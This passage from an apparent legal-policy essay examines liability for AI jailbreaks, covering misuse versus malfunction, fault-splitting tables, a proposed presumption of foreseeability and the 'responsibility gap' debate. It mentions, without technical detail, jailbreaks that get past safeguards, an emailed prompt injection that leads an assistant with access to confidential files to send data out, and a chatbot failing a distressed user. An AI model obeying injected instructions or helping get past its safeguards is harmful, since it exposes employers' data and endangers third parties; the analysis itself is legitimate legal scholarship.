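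For now, the developer usually decides whether a jailbreak is labelled misuse or malfunction. It holds the logs and has a financial interest in the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and publish how long the fixes took. They model it on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part. An outside body of this kind would give courts a description of the failure from someone other than the defendant.

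The case for letting a jailbreak count as both misuse and malfunction is stronger. Grading failures by severity addresses the worry that "malfunction" would lose its meaning, without treating a failed safeguard as if it had worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that its own categories are not "mutually exclusive".

It would be simpler to record separately whether a safeguard failed and whether anyone meant harm. The thief with the copied jailbreak meant harm and got past a safeguard. In the distressed woman's case, a safeguard failed but nobody meant harm. A killer who asks a chatbot a series of innocent-looking questions means harm, but no safeguard has failed if the chatbot had no rule against answering them. An insurer could base a policy on either fact, and a database could count each incident once.

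### Dividing fault between the user and the maker

Courts seldom have to choose between misuse and malfunction, because most American states let a jury divide fault by percentage. But the plaintiff first has to show that the maker was careless or that its product was defective. If experts jailbreak a well-tested and well-monitored model after three months of work, the plaintiff may be unable to show either, and the maker would then bear none of the fault.

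Suppose an injury costs $400,000, and the jury assigns 75% of the fault to the person who wrote the prompt and 25% to the maker. How much the maker pays then depends on who got hurt and on the state's rules.

| Injured person | Rule | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| The user | His own share reduces his award | $100,000 |
| The user | He gets nothing if he bears more than half the fault | $0 |
| A bystander | The company owes only its own share | $100,000 |
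| A bystander | The company owes the whole sum and can try to recover the rest from the user | $400,000 |

A bystander did nothing wrong, so his compensation isn't reduced for any fault of his own. But if the user has no money or can't be found, either the company or the bystander must bear the user's share of the loss. A rule that limits the company to its own share would leave the bystander $300,000 short. The European Union's new Directive avoids this by making the manufacturer owe the full amount, whatever a third party did.

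Making a company that is 25% at fault pay all the damages seems harsh, and honest customers would probably bear some of the cost through higher prices. But if a company that failed to stop a crime pays only its share, it pays less the more wicked the criminal is, because his share of the fault grows. For this reason, some American courts have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its share by pointing to the deliberate wrongdoer it should have guarded against. That seems right for safeguards meant mainly to protect strangers. It is harder to justify for the stripped model, because the company no longer controlled the model when someone misused it.

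The percentages are rough because a jury has to compare a theft with a failure to install a filter, and there is no common scale for the two. In the invented cases, a jury would probably assign almost no fault to the distressed woman, a modest share to the man who said he was writing a story, and most of the fault to the thief who copied the jailbreak. The company in the thief's case would still have to explain why it did nothing during the month the jailbreak was public.

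A prompt injection sent by email can involve four parties: the sender, the assistant's developer, the employer that connected the assistant to confidential files, and the worker. If the developer had warned employers to require human approval before the assistant sent anything outside the company, and this employer switched that step off, much of the fault could move from the developer to the employer.

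### Presuming that the maker could foresee the harm

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes shifting the burden of proof to AI companies. The paradox is that ordinary people can't predict how an AI system will fail, while the companies that could find out have little reason to look. Rane therefore wants courts to presume that AI is "foreseeably unforeseeable", meaning that it behaves in ways people would not. A company would need evidence to rebut this presumption in a particular case.

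Rane lists several kinds of evidence that would help. A company could publish a detailed analysis of the model's behaviour, including how it is likely to fail. It could have independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, and let outsiders check the data and code behind the tests, in confidence if necessary. It could also submit the model for review before anyone put it to a new use. Companies that did these things would be better protected in court. A separate presumption would keep AI out of decisions that could seriously harm people unless its makers showed good reason to allow it.

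Rane compares the proposal to *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that helped the passer-by hit by the falling flour barrel. Under this doctrine, an accident can itself be evidence of negligence if the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

The main worked example is an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian after failing to allow for jaywalkers. On Rane's approach, the pedestrian had no duty to foresee that a car might not account for them. To blame her, the company would have to show that it had given people adequate warning. Rane also cites an Autopilot lawsuit in which Tesla argued that the driver should have stepped in. The jury awarded $329 million, after the plaintiffs had hired a forensic expert to recover crash data.

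The proposal suits bystanders and distressed users well. Rane cites an experiment on teams of people and robots, which found that when a robot did something unexpected, people held the robot more accountable and its human teammate less. Rane thinks there may be wisdom in this instinct, because people can't be expected to model a machine the way they model one another. That is a good reason to be lenient with someone who trusted a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't apply to a jailbreaker, who worked to get the forbidden answer and got the behavior he hoped for.

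The testing requirement would also need to change to cover jailbreaks, because a representative sample of real uses contains few attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a random sample of 5,000 has about a 61% chance (0.9999^5000) of containing none. A company could pass such a test honestly and learn nothing about its safeguards, so courts should ask for adversarial testing as well.

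In their system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic publish many tests of how their models can go wrong, including results that embarrass the companies. Rane is therefore mistaken in writing that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no such tests. But the companies choose what to test and publish, so the mistake doesn't undermine Rane's demand for independent checks.

The presumption could also counter the fear of keeping records that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Under Rane's rule, a company that kept no records would have no evidence to rebut the presumption, so ignoring reports would be dangerous.

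Publishing everything would be dangerous too, since a full account of how a model fails would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a sensible limit, under which researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers straight away. The confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their paid programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks do not clearly allow even this limited disclosure.

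A presumption of foresight would matter less in a case against a leading developer than in one against a smaller company that had never tested for jailbreaks and wanted to plead ignorance. OpenAI and Anthropic have already said publicly that they expect jailbreaks, so the argument would be about whether they took enough care. Rane's list of evidence is more useful on that question than the presumption is.

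### Does an unforeseen prompt leave nobody to blame?

Matthias argued that people can't be responsible for what they didn't know enough to control. The developer of a jailbroken model can say that it knew jailbreaks happen but didn't know about the specific prompt used. If that excuses the developer, every new jailbreak creates a small responsibility gap.

A company should not be excused from responsibility for a theft just because it did not foresee that particular one. Suppose a company expects about 20 thefts a year through jailbreaks it hasn't yet seen, and releases its chatbot anyway. After each theft, it can truthfully say that it did not foresee that one. If that excused it every time, the company would bear no responsibility for any of the 20, although it expected roughly that number and could have reduced it.

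A defender of Matthias could reply that the company is responsible for the overall risk but not for any particular theft. This reply has some merit, because two companies with identical safeguards are equally careless even if only one happens to have a thief among its customers. But the defender then gives up most of the responsibility gap by conceding that the company controlled things that matter morally: whether to release the model, how wide to set the classifier's safety margin, how many people to put on monitoring, and whether to answer researchers' emails. The company can deserve blame for those choices without having known which prompt would expose them, just as a drunk driver can deserve blame without knowing whom he will hit.

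This argument also has a limit, because it describes the foreseen class broadly, and any prompt belongs to some class that is broad enough. "Someone will eventually get past the safeguards somehow" covers every possible jailbreak, and Rane's "foreseeably unforeseeable" has the same weakness. Any company can foresee jailbreaks in such general terms, so this kind of foresight can't distinguish a careful company from a careless one. A careful company does what its level of knowledge calls for, from fixing published jailbreaks to watching for attacks nobody had imagined. If it does all of this and a team of experts still gets past its safeguards, it is blameless, or close to it.

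The experts are still to blame, so there is no gap in responsibility. Somebody is to blame for almost every jailbreak that ends in a crime. The victim may be unable to collect from the experts, but that is a financial problem, which courts and insurers have long handled.

Matthias's argument fits the distressed woman much better. She wasn't attacking the chatbot and meant no harm. Suppose the company had also tested long conversations thoroughly, watched for signs of danger and fixed the problems it found, but the chatbot failed her anyway. Then nobody would have done anything wrong. If AI has opened a responsibility gap, it is in a case like this, with no jailbreak. Under strict liability, the company would still owe her compensation if her lawyers could prove a defect.
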